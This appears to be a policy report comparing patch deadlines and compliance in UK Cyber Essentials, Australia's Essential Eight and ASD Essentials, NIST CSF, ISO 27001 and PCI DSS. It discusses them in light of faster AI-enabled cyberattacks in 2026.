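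## The UK's Cyber Essentials and its 14-day rule

Cyber Essentials gives organisations in the UK up to 14 days to install a serious security update, even on internet-facing systems. In April 2026 the scheme began failing every applicant that misses this deadline. Seven months later the NCSC, which writes the scheme's requirements, told organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours.

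### Who gets certified, and against what

An organisation can get the basic certificate through a self-assessment. It answers questions about the scheme's five groups of measures, and a director or board member signs a declaration. A certification body then decides whether to award the certificate, and may ask for evidence. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit.

Some organisations apply for Cyber Essentials certification because their customers expect it. The government's page *Cyber Essentials scheme* says a certificate lets a business bid for public contracts that involve financial or personal data. In a document marking the scheme's first decade, the NCSC describes a joint statement with large banks, including Barclays and Lloyds, promoting Cyber Essentials in supply chains.

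The scheme's aim is modest. IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025) describes the five groups as protection against "the most common cyber attacks". NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* specifies that the designers had in mind an attacker who comes in from the internet using publicly known tools. They considered many other measures but kept to the original five groups, partly because each addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants. The government's page goes further, claiming that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

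The brochure's description of the attacker now covers far more than it used to. ARTEX is publicly known, and open-weight models as capable as Astra may follow in 2027. An attacker using such a model would still fit the scheme's threat model, but the five groups of measures might no longer be enough.

Applicants can also choose to certify the whole organisation or a separately managed part of it, as long as they include staff devices and any cloud services. A contractor's own laptop is outside the assessment, even if the contractor uses it to log in to the company's systems. Since April applicants have had to describe everything they leave out. Customers can look up what a certificate covers, but IASME does not publish the descriptions of what was left out, so customers may have to ask for that information.

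### What the rule covers

The 14 days run from the release of a fix. The rule applies if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high risk, if its CVSS score is 7 or above, or if the vendor gives no information about severity. A vendor-approved workaround, such as a change of settings, counts as a fix. The NCSC strongly recommends installing all other updates within 14 days, but does not require it.

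| Situation | Does it break the 14-day rule? |
|---|---|
| A company installs a critical firewall update on day 13, although attacks began on day 1 | No |
| A company installs the same update on day 15, although nobody has attacked the flaw | Yes |
| A flaw that the vendor rates "medium", with a score of 6.5, is still unpatched after two months of attacks | No |
| A company takes 20 days to install an update whose vendor gave no severity | Yes |
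| The vendor of a supported product has not yet released a fix for a critical flaw | No |

Unlike the US directive, the rule depends only on a flaw's severity, not on whether attackers are using it or whether the system faces the internet. A US agency has three days to fix a medium-severity flaw that attackers are exploiting automatically on exposed systems, while a certified British company has no fixed deadline. However, a shop owner can follow the British rule without knowing anything about attackers.

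Cyber Essentials also requires a company to turn on automatic updates where possible, and to remove software that the vendor no longer supports or cut it off from the internet. These two requirements probably protect a small company more than the deadline does. A laptop that updates itself overnight will usually have the fix long before day 14, so the deadline matters most for systems that someone has to update by hand. These often include the firewalls and web servers that attackers can reach first.

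### What changed in April 2026

Version 3.3 of the requirements applies to assessments started since 27 April 2026. The 14-day limit is unchanged, but the marking is much stricter. One question asks whether the applicant installs all high-risk and critical updates for operating systems, routers and firewalls within 14 days, and another asks the same about applications. If the answer to either question is no, the applicant now fails, however well it does elsewhere.

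An applicant also fails if it leaves multi-factor authentication off a cloud service that offers it, even if the provider charges extra. Multi-factor authentication requires users to log in with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. This change may be more useful than the one on updates, because the attackers of autumn 2026 relied heavily on default and leaked passwords. But it mainly protects people's accounts. A program that reads files from cloud storage usually identifies itself with a secret key and can't approve a prompt on a phone, so multi-factor authentication won't help if a developer publishes that key by mistake.

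The stricter marking will take a while to reach everyone. Organisations that opened an assessment account before the change had six months to certify under the old version. Certificates last a year, so some issued under the old marking could remain valid until October 2027.

A deadline is also hard to verify with a test on a single day. An auditor who scans a laptop in June can see that an update is overdue, but can't easily tell whether the company installed March's update on day 5 or day 50. To discourage late patching between audits, IASME has the director who signs the declaration accept responsibility for complying all year. Companies can no longer correct their self-assessment after the Plus audit begins, and a company that fails the audit's retest loses its basic certificate as well. These rules make a false answer riskier, but the last two affect only companies that apply for Plus.

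### Hours for the advice, 14 days for the certificate

The NCSC gave newer advice in its 1 December post on the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies quotes the post as asking organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". Infosecurity Magazine summarises it as asking them to identify and "address" vulnerabilities within hours, which also allows other measures, such as disconnecting a system until someone can patch it.

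NCSC's advice on patching was stricter than its certificate's requirements well before Astra. The Stack reported that earlier NCSC guidance suggested updating internet-facing services within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week. According to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024), the guidance allowed 14 days for internal or air-gapped systems (those with no connection to outside networks). So in 2024 a certified company could take 14 days to patch its web server, the same time NCSC advised for internal or air-gapped systems.

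NCSC's advice to patch within hours is technically compatible with Cyber Essentials, which also calls for organisations to install updates as soon as possible and sets 14 days as the maximum. A company that patches its firewall in six hours satisfies both. But one that patches on day 13 gets the same certificate, and if "within hours" means a day at most, it has waited 13 times as long as NCSC advises.

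A certificate is therefore poor evidence that a supplier follows NCSC's current advice for its most exposed systems, and a customer who cares about this has to ask separately. The most useful figure to ask for is probably the time between a vendor releasing a patch and the supplier applying it to systems at the edge of its network. KBY Technologies expects company boards to start requesting this figure.

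### PHP2Shell and the first two weeks

Researchers at the security firm Calif found two flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell, with help from an AI model. The details leaked two days before the planned announcement, so the PHP team rushed out a fix on 21 October 2026. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws within hours. Under Cyber Essentials' 14-day rule, a certified company had until 4 November to install the fix.

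Many website owners took longer. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that did not show a fixed version on 22 October:

| Who installs PHP updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of the cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

More than three quarters of the sites in the second group would have missed a 14-day deadline. The true share may be lower, because some Linux systems install a fix without changing the version number that IPinfo can see. The sites also weren't a sample of certified British companies, which may well update faster. Still, most of the cloud sites that did not update were already out of date before the flaws appeared, so their owners would probably have ignored a three-day deadline too. Having someone else install the updates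 made a much larger difference than a shorter deadline probably would.

The delay did less damage than many people had feared. By about three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit on live systems. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that the break-ins mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

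Cyber Essentials has a rule about such pages that does not depend on patching speed. A company must block access to them from the internet unless it has a documented business need and either uses multi-factor authentication or accepts connections only from a short list of trusted addresses, with properly managed passwords. The address list would have kept most attackers away from the page, but multi-factor authentication may not have helped, because attackers could exploit the PHP flaws without logging in. NCSC could close this content gap by requiring the list in every case, though administrators who work from changing addresses would then need another route, such as a company VPN.

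NCSC treated 14 days as too long to wait during this emergency. It advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline, and the Metropolitan Police and others took websites down as a precaution. Alerts like this can make up for the scheme's slow patching deadline, but the scheme doesn't require anyone to follow them. Organisations would also take them somewhat less seriously if NCSC had to issue them every week.

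### Where the 92% comes from

The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. NCSC attributes the figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones, so it can't separate the effect of the scheme from other differences between the two groups.

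Those differences could be large. Suppose careful companies make 1 claim a year per 100 companies and careless ones make 10. If every certified company is careful but only a tenth of uncertified ones are, the uncertified group will make 9.1 claims per 100. Certified companies would then make 89% fewer claims even if certification had changed nothing. The careful companies may be safer because they install updates and use strong logins. In that case the measures work, but it would be a mistake to credit the certificate, because the companies had already taken those measures.

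Free insurance could distort the comparison too. A company that pays for a policy has thought about cyber attacks and probably knows how to claim. One that received a policy with its certificate may forget it has one, or may have less cover and so less reason to claim. Either would lead to fewer claims even if attacks were just as common.

There appears to be no controlled study of the five groups of measures, and the rest of the evidence is mostly opinion. In a survey of users reported by SC Media UK, 86% agreed that the scheme had improved senior managers' understanding of cyber risks, and 71% that it had made their organisation take security more seriously. Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving suppliers. But organisations that check their suppliers are also likely to be careful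 in other ways, which may partly explain the difference.

A new government fund could produce better evidence on whether certification reduces incidents. The £2.4 million fund, announced on 3 November, gives small and medium-sized businesses 75% off a new certificate, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. If more businesses apply than the fund can pay for, the government could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' later incidents with the losers'. The two groups would be alike apart from the discount, though some losers would get certified anyway, which would make the effect of certification look smaller.

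The figure is also old. The government was already using it in May 2025, in *Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025), about a year before a model first completed AISI's simulated company attack and more than a year before ARTEX came out. The insurer's data therefore mostly covers attacks that people planned and carried out. Cheap AI tools could make the scheme look even better, because they try easy targets in large numbers and certified companies should be harder targets. Models that can get through a hardened network on their own could make it look worse. Claims from 2026 and 2027, sorted by how the attacker got in, would help show which effect is larger.

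### A low floor that few companies have reached

The government recommended Cyber Essentials against AI attacks in an open letter in April 2026, but most businesses had probably never heard of the scheme. The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey has put awareness at about 12% of businesses, and the share with a certificate must be lower.

The best argument for keeping the requirements achievable is that a company that never updates its server gains far more from starting to patch within 14 days than a well-run company gains from cutting the deadline to one day. If a stricter rule put off companies that patch late or never, it could leave the country less secure overall. techUK reports that, according to NCSC's Annual Review, even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that victims had not patched in time. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK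 firms* reports that NCSC's head, Richard Horne, calls the scheme a starting point and not "the end goal".

Even 14 days may be too short for some applicants. More than 17,000 new flaws appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database in each of October and November, about four times the monthly average for 2025, according to IPinfo. A commentary published by the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) warned in May that companies seeking certification would find that their patching process "cannot absorb the incoming volume". Rushing also has risks. The US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network.

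The case against the 14-day limit is that people treat an official limit as a safe one. A manager who reads that NCSC considers 14 days "reasonable" could easily conclude that waiting until day 13 is fine. According to KBY Technologies, NCSC now warns that a company's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. But NCSC left its own deadline unchanged in April. A company that reads on a government website that the scheme stops almost all threats has little reason to look for stricter advice.

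Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different systems. The practical objections to a shorter deadline are strongest for a company's many internal computers and programs, while the danger of waiting is greatest for the few systems that are reachable from the internet. NCSC could keep 14 days for internal systems and set a shorter limit for internet-facing ones, as its guidance did in 2024. A five-day limit would still be much longer than "within hours", but it would have cut the permitted exposure to PHP2Shell by almost two thirds.

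For a small company that uses cloud services and automatic updates, the shorter limit might apply only to its router or firewall. A company that runs its own web servers and has nobody on duty at weekends would find the limit harder to meet. NCSC could let such a company comply by disconnecting the affected system until someone can patch it. Alternatively, it could introduce the limit first in Cyber Essentials Plus, whose applicants already accept an outside audit.

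## Australia's Essential Eight and the framework replacing it

Since 2023, Australia's Essential Eight has set a 48-hour deadline for patching critical flaws in internet-facing systems, much shorter than the deadline in Cyber Essentials. But in 2025 only 22% of federal government bodies met the full standard the government sets for its departments. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that writes the framework, is replacing it with one that gives organisations more choice in how they protect themselves.

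### Eight strategies and four levels

The Essential Eight dates from 2017. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), a report to Parliament, gives the share of federal bodies that reached Level Two, the level the government requires, on each strategy:

| Strategy | What it involves | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Install fixes for programs | 44% | 45% | 56% |
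| Patch operating systems | Install fixes for Windows and the like | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask for more than a password | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Limit who can change important settings | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | Let only approved programs run | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Check the small programs inside documents | 64% | 68% | 81% |
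| User application hardening | Remove or limit risky features | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | Keep copies of systems and data | 70% | 59% | 67% |

An organisation gets a level from zero to three on each strategy, and Level Zero means it does not meet Level One. Its overall level is that of its weakest strategy. Since July 2022, about 100 federal departments and agencies have had to reach Level Two on all eight strategies. They can use a substitute measure if it protects them equally well.

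Level Two requires more than Cyber Essentials, including backups, application control, and monitoring of internet-facing servers' logs for signs of a break-in. AISI's tests had no such monitoring, so they don't show how much it would help.

ASD designed the higher levels for attackers with better methods and more careful targeting. Tools such as ARTEX now let attackers go after unimportant targets with few resources, so an organisation that settled for Level One may need to reconsider.

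### How the deadline became 48 hours

ASD revised the framework in November 2023 after assessing how long attackers took, on average, to exploit a vulnerability. ASD (2023) did not publish the average in its announcement, but it shortened the deadlines for the most exposed systems and lengthened one for internal computers to compensate:

| System and flaw | Before | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
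| Internet-facing, working exploit exists | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Internet-facing, vendor rates the flaw critical, no known exploit | 2 weeks | 48 hours |
| Internet-facing, any other flaw | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Browsers, email and office programs (Level One) | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Operating systems of internal computers (Level Two) | 2 weeks | 1 month |

The revision therefore extended an existing 48-hour deadline to critical flaws without a known exploit, which is useful because attackers can keep an exploit secret. CISA made a similar trade-off in the US two and a half years later, with shorter deadlines for exposed systems and longer ones elsewhere.

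If an exploit appears two days after the patch, an organisation that meets the 48-hour deadline is not exposed to it, while one that meets Cyber Essentials' 14-day deadline can be exposed for 12 days. But ASD's November 2026 alert, *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, reported that attackers had exploited some flaws within 48 hours of a patch or other advice becoming available. An organisation could have met the 48-hour deadline and still been open to those attacks. This is a content gap, though a much smaller one than the 14-day deadline leaves.

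Under *ISM-1876*, the matching requirement in ASD's larger Information Security Manual, an organisation must apply a patch within 48 hours of its release if a working exploit exists. This deadline can pass before the exploit appears. Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a flaw it rates "high", and an exploit appears on day 5. Until then the organisation had two weeks from the release to apply the patch, but now it is already overdue. A sensible organisation would give itself 48 hours from day 5, but an auditor would have to decide whether that complies.

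Patching by hand within two days is also difficult, as the slow response of many cloud server owners to PHP2Shell showed.

### Who meets the standard

ASD's figures come from a survey of federal bodies about their position in June 2025, which 180 bodies, or 94% of the total, answered. The share at Level Two or above on all eight strategies was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Multi-factor authentication was the main obstacle. Only 34% reached Level Two on it, and about two thirds of those bodies also reached Level Two on the other seven strategies.

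The patching figures are more encouraging. The November 2023 revision made the Level Two requirements for patching applications stricter, yet the share of bodies that met them held steady in 2024 and then rose to 56%. This is some evidence that a regulator can shorten a deadline without reducing compliance. The rise for operating systems is harder to interpret, because organisations also got more time to patch their internal computers.

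Old technology partly explains the poor compliance. In 2025, 59% of bodies told ASD that it had made the Essential Eight harder to implement, down from 71% the year before. The main reasons they gave for still using it were a lack of money or of a suitable replacement. A shorter patch deadline does not protect a system if its vendor no longer issues fixes.

ASD's survey also relies largely on what organisations report about themselves, and the results can vary greatly with the questions asked. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* notes that 92% of the 100 departments and agencies that assessed themselves against the government's wider security policy rated their compliance "effective". That assessment covers subjects such as document handling, and a somewhat different group of bodies, so it does not contradict the 22%. But a minister who saw only the 92% could easily misjudge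 the state of cyber security.

Outside checks are few, and their results are less favourable. In the 2024–25 financial year, ASD's experts assessed the maturity of seven high-priority bodies. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance* reports that the national audit office found shortcomings in seven of eight key controls at the Department of Parliamentary Services, which had for years been required to reach Level Two.

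### Why agencies seemed to go backwards

The fall from 25% to 15% could have happened without government security getting worse, because ASD tightened Level Two in November 2023. Suppose an agency met Level Two on everything in June 2023, and its staff logged in with a password and a code from a phone. Level Two now required login methods that resist phishing, and a phone code does not, because a fake login page can ask for it and pass it on to the real one. By June 2024 the agency would have dropped to Level One overall without changing anything.

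ASD accepts that this happened. According to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck, ASD's head of cyber security resilience, said the agency had kept adding defences against new attack methods to the existing levels. Agencies whose defences stayed the same therefore seemed to get worse.

The lower scores were still partly fair, because attackers had become better at stealing login codes and the agency in the example was less safe than before. The score measured protection against current attacks reasonably well, but it reflected the agency's own progress poorly. ASD could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing the 2024 results under both the old and new rules.

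ASD promised its 2026 report to Parliament, with the next compliance figures, by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The previous edition is dated November 2025 but did not reach Parliament until February 2026, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026). The latest compliance data is about 17 months old and predates both Claude Mythos and ARTEX.

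### What ASD said about frontier AI

Two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, ASD (2026) advised organisations to follow the Essential Eight and its manual, and to adopt a "patch every day" mentality. It suggested installing all patches regardless of severity, since attackers can combine minor flaws and the people who rate flaws may not keep up with new discoveries. It also asked organisations to reconsider how long they test patches before installing them.

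Like NCSC, ASD changed its advice faster than its requirements, so this advice is stricter than the framework ASD recommends. The Essential Eight allows two weeks to patch many flaws in internet-facing systems and a month to patch the operating systems of internal computers. Its 48-hour deadline also depends partly on vendors' severity ratings, which ASD thinks may arrive too late.

In a second statement on 30 April, updated on 8 May, ASD (2026) concluded that existing defences, "when properly implemented, remain an effective friction against AI‑enabled attacks". It based this on AISI's first tests of Mythos, in which the model often got stuck in more complex or divided networks. The test networks had no defenders.

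The point about divided networks is weaker now that newer models have got through both AISI's industrial range and the separated networks of Zero Energy. "Friction" still reasonably describes the defences' effect in Zero Energy, because an older model never got through and the newer ones needed hours. ASD's point about defenders remains untested.

ASD also warned that it was no longer safe to assume that hostile actors are many months behind the frontier. Researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's methods for finding flaws. Finding flaws is only part of an attack, however, and the later British estimates put open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind on complete attacks on networks. Even that lag is far too short for a framework that went almost three years without an update.

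By October ASD sounded more alarmed. In its annual threat report, it called AI the "defining force" in cyber threats over the past year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity, up 80% on the year before. Some of that increase may come from ASD detecting or reporting more, so it does not measure how much AI has increased attacks.

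### The instruction to fix the basics first

The Department of Home Affairs, which runs the security policy for federal bodies, gave similar advice in its Policy Advisory 001-2026. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory warned of AI cutting the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from days to hours. The department told agencies to respond by implementing the Essential Eight and ASD's manual, and said they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected.

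iTnews describes the advisory as mandatory. But the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025) calls such advisories "guidance products" that help agencies carry out the policy. The firm obligation is the policy's existing requirement to reach Level Two, which most federal bodies had not met a year earlier.

Fixing the basics first is sensible for those bodies. An agency that takes a month to patch its web server gains more from patching it in two days than from buying an AI product, and ASD warns that badly installed AI can create new risks. But if attackers need only hours, an agency that follows the advisory fully can still patch too late, because the Essential Eight allows it two days. In its April statements, ASD went further and told organisations that the basics would not be enough and that they should consider using AI to find their own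 vulnerabilities.

### How ASD Essentials works

ASD launched the replacement, ASD Essentials, in mid-October 2026. The launch notice describes it as a framework for federal bodies, critical infrastructure operators and large organisations. The first three chapters cover ordinary company IT, the technology that runs industrial equipment, and organisations that work entirely with cloud services.

Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) explains the three parts of each chapter. "Principles" are the results an organisation should achieve, and "actions" are what it should do to achieve them. "Domains" are groups of business functions and equipment that face similar risks. For instance, an agency might treat its login systems as one domain and apply the actions there before applying them to staff laptops.

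The biggest change for agencies is in how they report. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, they will report on each area separately and support their effectiveness ratings with tests. They should start with identity services, which control who can log in, and internet-facing devices. That order makes sense given the password-based attacks of autumn 2026.

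Separate reports also solve a problem with the Essential Eight's scoring, which set an agency's overall level by its weakest strategy. An agency that patched its firewall within an hour but had poor backups got the same level as one that did both badly. This rule makes some sense because attackers look for weak points, but poor backups do not let an intruder in. With separate ratings, managers can see which problem they have, but Parliament may lose the single percentage that made poor compliance easy to notice.

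### What happens to the patch deadlines

ASD's launch notice does not mention patch deadlines, but the 48-hour rule remains in at least two places. ASD is keeping the Essential Eight available during the transition, and organisations must keep meeting their current legal obligations until regulators change them. iTnews reports that agencies will be assessed against both frameworks in 2027.

The rule is also in the Information Security Manual, which ASD says is consistent with the Essentials. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists dozens of amendments, including several shorter time limits. Organisations should now commission vulnerability assessments and penetration tests at least every six months (previously every year) and search for hidden intruders at least every three months. None of the listed changes alters a patch deadline.

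Some of the additions deal with weaknesses that patches cannot fix. The manual now recommends that programs use short-lived credentials where possible, and that organisations change or revoke a program's password or key if they find it stored in readable form. This would have helped against attackers who searched public code for leaked secrets. But the manual sets no deadline for changing or revoking them, and an AI agent can exploit a leaked secret within minutes.

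In June, Horlyck expected ASD to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and to retire it in 24. The 48-hour rule may then become less binding, because Level Two is a fixed requirement for federal departments, whereas organisations apply the manual according to their own assessment of the risks. The government could keep the deadline compulsory by writing it into its own security policy.

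### Did AI make the Essential Eight obsolete?

Commentary on the change often links it to AI. An article in TelcoNews Australia notes that the Essential Eight predates generative AI and has no controls for it. Cyber Daily's *ASD says it will retire the Essential Eight within next 2 years* (2026) lists AI agents among Horlyck's reasons, although its quotations mention only the cloud.

ASD's main reasons were different. Horlyck said the framework dates from a time when organisations ran most of their own computers, and its measures fit poorly when a cloud provider shares the work. The other reason was the maturity levels, whose requirements kept changing. When ASD (2026) opened its consultation on the new framework in June, it emphasised flexibility and did not mention AI.

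The timing also suggests that AI was not the main reason for replacing the Essential Eight. ASD recommended the framework as a defence against frontier AI in April, two months before it announced the replacement, and probably would not have done so if it thought AI had made the framework ineffective. ASD cites changing threats among its reasons for the new framework, and AI is clearly one of those threats, but the Essential Eight's retirement is weak evidence that its strategies fail against AI-driven attacks.

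Some of the proposed additions would help little against attacks by frontier AI. In IDM's *Rethinking the Essential Eight*, Ghaith Kayed argues for an "Essential Ten" that adds protecting AI models from tampering and tracking the sources of their training data. Both strategies would protect an organisation's own AI systems but not its ordinary servers.

Application control blocks every program that is not on an approved list, whoever wrote it. It therefore does not need to detect malicious programs, although Kayed also argues that it must learn to detect evasive ones written by AI. An attacker can get around it by misusing approved programs, which is why ASD tightened this strategy in 2023. The need to keep such lists current supports frequent updates more than it supports abandoning the strategy.

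### Flexibility against a deadline anyone can check

The new framework should be easier to update. ASD's Jayden Cooke said the agency can add guidance as threats change without redesigning the model or "creating regulatory impacts", according to techpartner.news' *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*. This would let ASD respond to a new kind of attack without lowering every agency's score. But agencies can ignore guidance that has no regulatory effect, and many have missed even the compulsory standard.

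Almost anyone can check whether an agency met a patching deadline by comparing the date the vendor released the patch with the date the agency installed it. Judging whether a domain is well protected takes much more skill. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, said that asking whether security works is better than box-ticking, but that "someone has to answer it". Australia has just over 400 registered government security assessors, who mostly serve government and big business.

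Tests could still be a clear improvement if agencies do them well. A tester might find a leaked password or a forgotten supplier portal that no patch deadline covers, and agencies would find it harder to mislead a tester than to give misleading answers in a survey. But a good result does not show whether an agency will fix the next critical firewall flaw in two days or twenty.

ASD could combine the two by requiring agencies to include patching times for internet-facing devices in their test evidence, while letting them decide how to protect less exposed systems. The assessments against both frameworks in 2027 should show whether this is necessary. If many agencies get good ratings under the Essentials while missing the 48-hour deadline, ASD will need to explain why that is safe.

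## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001 and PCI DSS

A company that follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001 and PCI DSS can leave a critical flaw on its website unpatched for four weeks after attackers start exploiting it, and still pass its audits. NIST's framework, like ASD Essentials, states results to achieve and sets no patch deadlines. ISO 27001 lets each company set its own. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, allows a month to patch critical flaws.

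### Six functions and no deadlines

NIST's framework consists of 106 results grouped under six functions. The original version had five functions, and NIST added "govern" in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). These examples follow the framework's wording as Megas and colleagues reproduce it in NIST's draft supplement on AI:

| Function | Example of a result |
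|---|---|
| Govern | Set and maintain statements of how much risk the organisation accepts |
| Identify | Identify, validate and record vulnerabilities |
| Protect | Maintain, replace and remove software "commensurate with risk" |
| Detect | Monitor networks for signs of trouble |
| Respond | Contain incidents |
| Recover | Choose, prioritise and carry out recovery actions |

None of these results has a time limit, so a company has contained an incident whether it cuts off the intruder after ten minutes or ten weeks. The difference matters when some attackers using ARTEX need less than three hours to gain privileged access.

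More detailed NIST documents don't supply the missing numbers either. NIST links the result on maintaining software to a control in its much longer catalogue, SP 800-53. That control tells organisations to install security updates within a set period of their release, but each organisation chooses the period itself.

The framework sets no patching deadlines that could become too slow, so NIST doesn't have to revise it when attackers speed up. This also makes it suitable for very different users. A hospital may need weeks to test an update for a scanner that patients depend on, while an online shop can often update its website the same day. But the framework won't tell a company how fast to patch, and the companies that don't already know probably need the most help.

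NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, so "we follow NIST" is usually a company's own description of itself.

### ISO 27001 and the company's own rules

ISO 27001 requires a company to make decisions that an auditor can check, though it sets no patch deadlines. The company first defines the scope, meaning the parts of the business the certificate will cover. It then assesses the risks to those parts and chooses security measures. The 2022 edition lists 93 measures in an annex, and the company must write down which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

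One of the 93 controls in ISO 27001 deals with vulnerabilities. The company has to obtain information about flaws in its systems, evaluate its exposure and take "appropriate" measures. Companies usually write a policy with deadlines for each level of severity. An auditor can challenge a policy that allows 90 days for critical flaws, but the standard doesn't set a maximum.

An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. An outside certification body audits the company before issuing it, carries out a smaller "surveillance" audit at least once a year, and does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Auditors work from samples, so they might check the records for a few dozen updates out of thousands.

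At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 200-fold over a certificate's three-year life.

ISO 27001 does, however, require the company to repeat its risk assessment between audits, at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. The 2022 edition also added a measure on collecting information about threats. A careful company could have read AISI's results on 1 December and cut its patch deadline from 30 days to one that same week, with no change to the standard. But a less careful company could decide that a new AI model is not a significant change to its business, and it too could keep its certificate, at least until an auditor asked about that decision.

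### PCI DSS and the one-month deadline

PCI DSS is much more specific. It applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to systems connected to them. Large merchants usually need a yearly assessment by an outside assessor, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. Version 4.0.1, which the PCI Security Standards Council published in June 2024, sets these intervals among others:

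| Task | Interval |
|---|---|
| Install patches for critical flaws | Within one month of release |
| Install other security patches | A period the company chooses according to risk |
| Review security logs | Daily |
| Check important files for unauthorised changes | Weekly |
| Scan for vulnerabilities from inside and outside | Every three months |
| Review who has access to what | Every six months |
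| Test the defences with simulated attacks | Yearly, and after significant changes |

PCI DSS's one-month deadline for patching critical flaws is about twice as long as Cyber Essentials' deadline, ten times as long as CISA's shortest and fifteen times as long as the Essential Eight's 48 hours. Version 4.0 briefly extended the one-month limit to high-severity flaws, but version 4.0.1 restricted it to critical ones again.

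The company decides which flaws are critical. It must base its ranking on recognised sources, but it can also consider its own circumstances. If it ranks a flaw "high", it can choose its own patching period. Cyber Essentials leaves less room for judgement because its 14-day rule applies to flaws at or above a fixed CVSS score.

PCI DSS prepares companies for a fast attack better than Cyber Essentials does in other ways. Unlike Cyber Essentials, it requires them to use automated tools to review their logs and to have someone available around the clock to respond to incidents. But if a company relied on a daily review alone, an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy could begin just after one review and finish before the next.

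### One flaw under all three standards

Suppose an online furniture shop follows all three standards. Its written policy, which its ISO auditor has accepted, gives staff 30 days to fix critical flaws on the payment website and 60 days on systems kept separate from card data, such as a supplier portal. The shop uses the same periods to define "commensurate with risk" under NIST's framework.

On 1 March a vendor releases a patch for a critical flaw in the web server software that the shop uses for both systems. A working exploit appears on 3 March.

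| Date | Event | Does the shop break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | An outside company scans the payment website and finds nothing | No |
| 1 March | The vendor publishes the flaw and the patch | No |
| 3 March | Attackers start using the exploit | No |
| 31 March | The shop patches the payment website | No |
| 30 April | The shop patches the supplier portal | No |
| 20 May | The next outside scan finds nothing | No |
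| September | The PCI assessor sees a critical patch installed within a month | No |
| November | The ISO auditor sees that staff followed the policy | No |

The payment website is exposed for 28 days and the portal for 58. If the shop followed Cyber Essentials' 14-day rule, both would be exposed for at most 12 days.

An auditor is unlikely to object, because by the time of the audit the flaw is fixed and the paperwork is in order. A strict ISO auditor might still argue that waiting four weeks was not an "appropriate" measure once attacks had begun, but the shop could reply that the auditor had accepted the policy the year before. This is mainly a content gap, since the shop did what it had promised and was still open to attack.

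The standards are more useful if the shop makes a mistake. If staff forget to patch the payment website, the scan on 20 May should find the flaw, 78 days after the exploit appeared. The shop would then have to fix it and pass another scan. If staff forget to patch the portal, the PCI scans may never reach it. The shop's own checks under ISO 27001 should find the flaw, but if they don't, the next outside check is in November. An auditor who picked 20 of the shop's 500 systems at random would have a 4% chance of including the portal.

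An attacker may trigger an alarm well before any of these dates. The outcome then depends much more on the shop's monitoring and the person on call than on its patch policy.

### NIST's draft on AI-enabled attacks

NIST has started to consider what faster attacks mean for its framework. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, it gives each of the framework's 106 outcomes a priority from 1 to 3 in each of the profile's three areas, one of which is "thwarting" attackers who use AI. NIST calls priority 3 "foundational" and warns that it does not mean low priority.

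The part on thwarting attacks describes three ways in which attackers use AI. They can write more convincing phishing messages and fake recordings, create malware that ordinary scanners miss, and have AI agents carry out several stages of an attack. The autumn 2026 campaigns mostly fit the last of these. These are some of the draft's entries for this part:

| Result | Priority | What the draft adds |
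|---|---|---|
| Identify and record vulnerabilities | 1 | Find and fix them faster than earlier policy required |
| Choose responses to risks | 1 | The risk is higher, but the controls stay the same |
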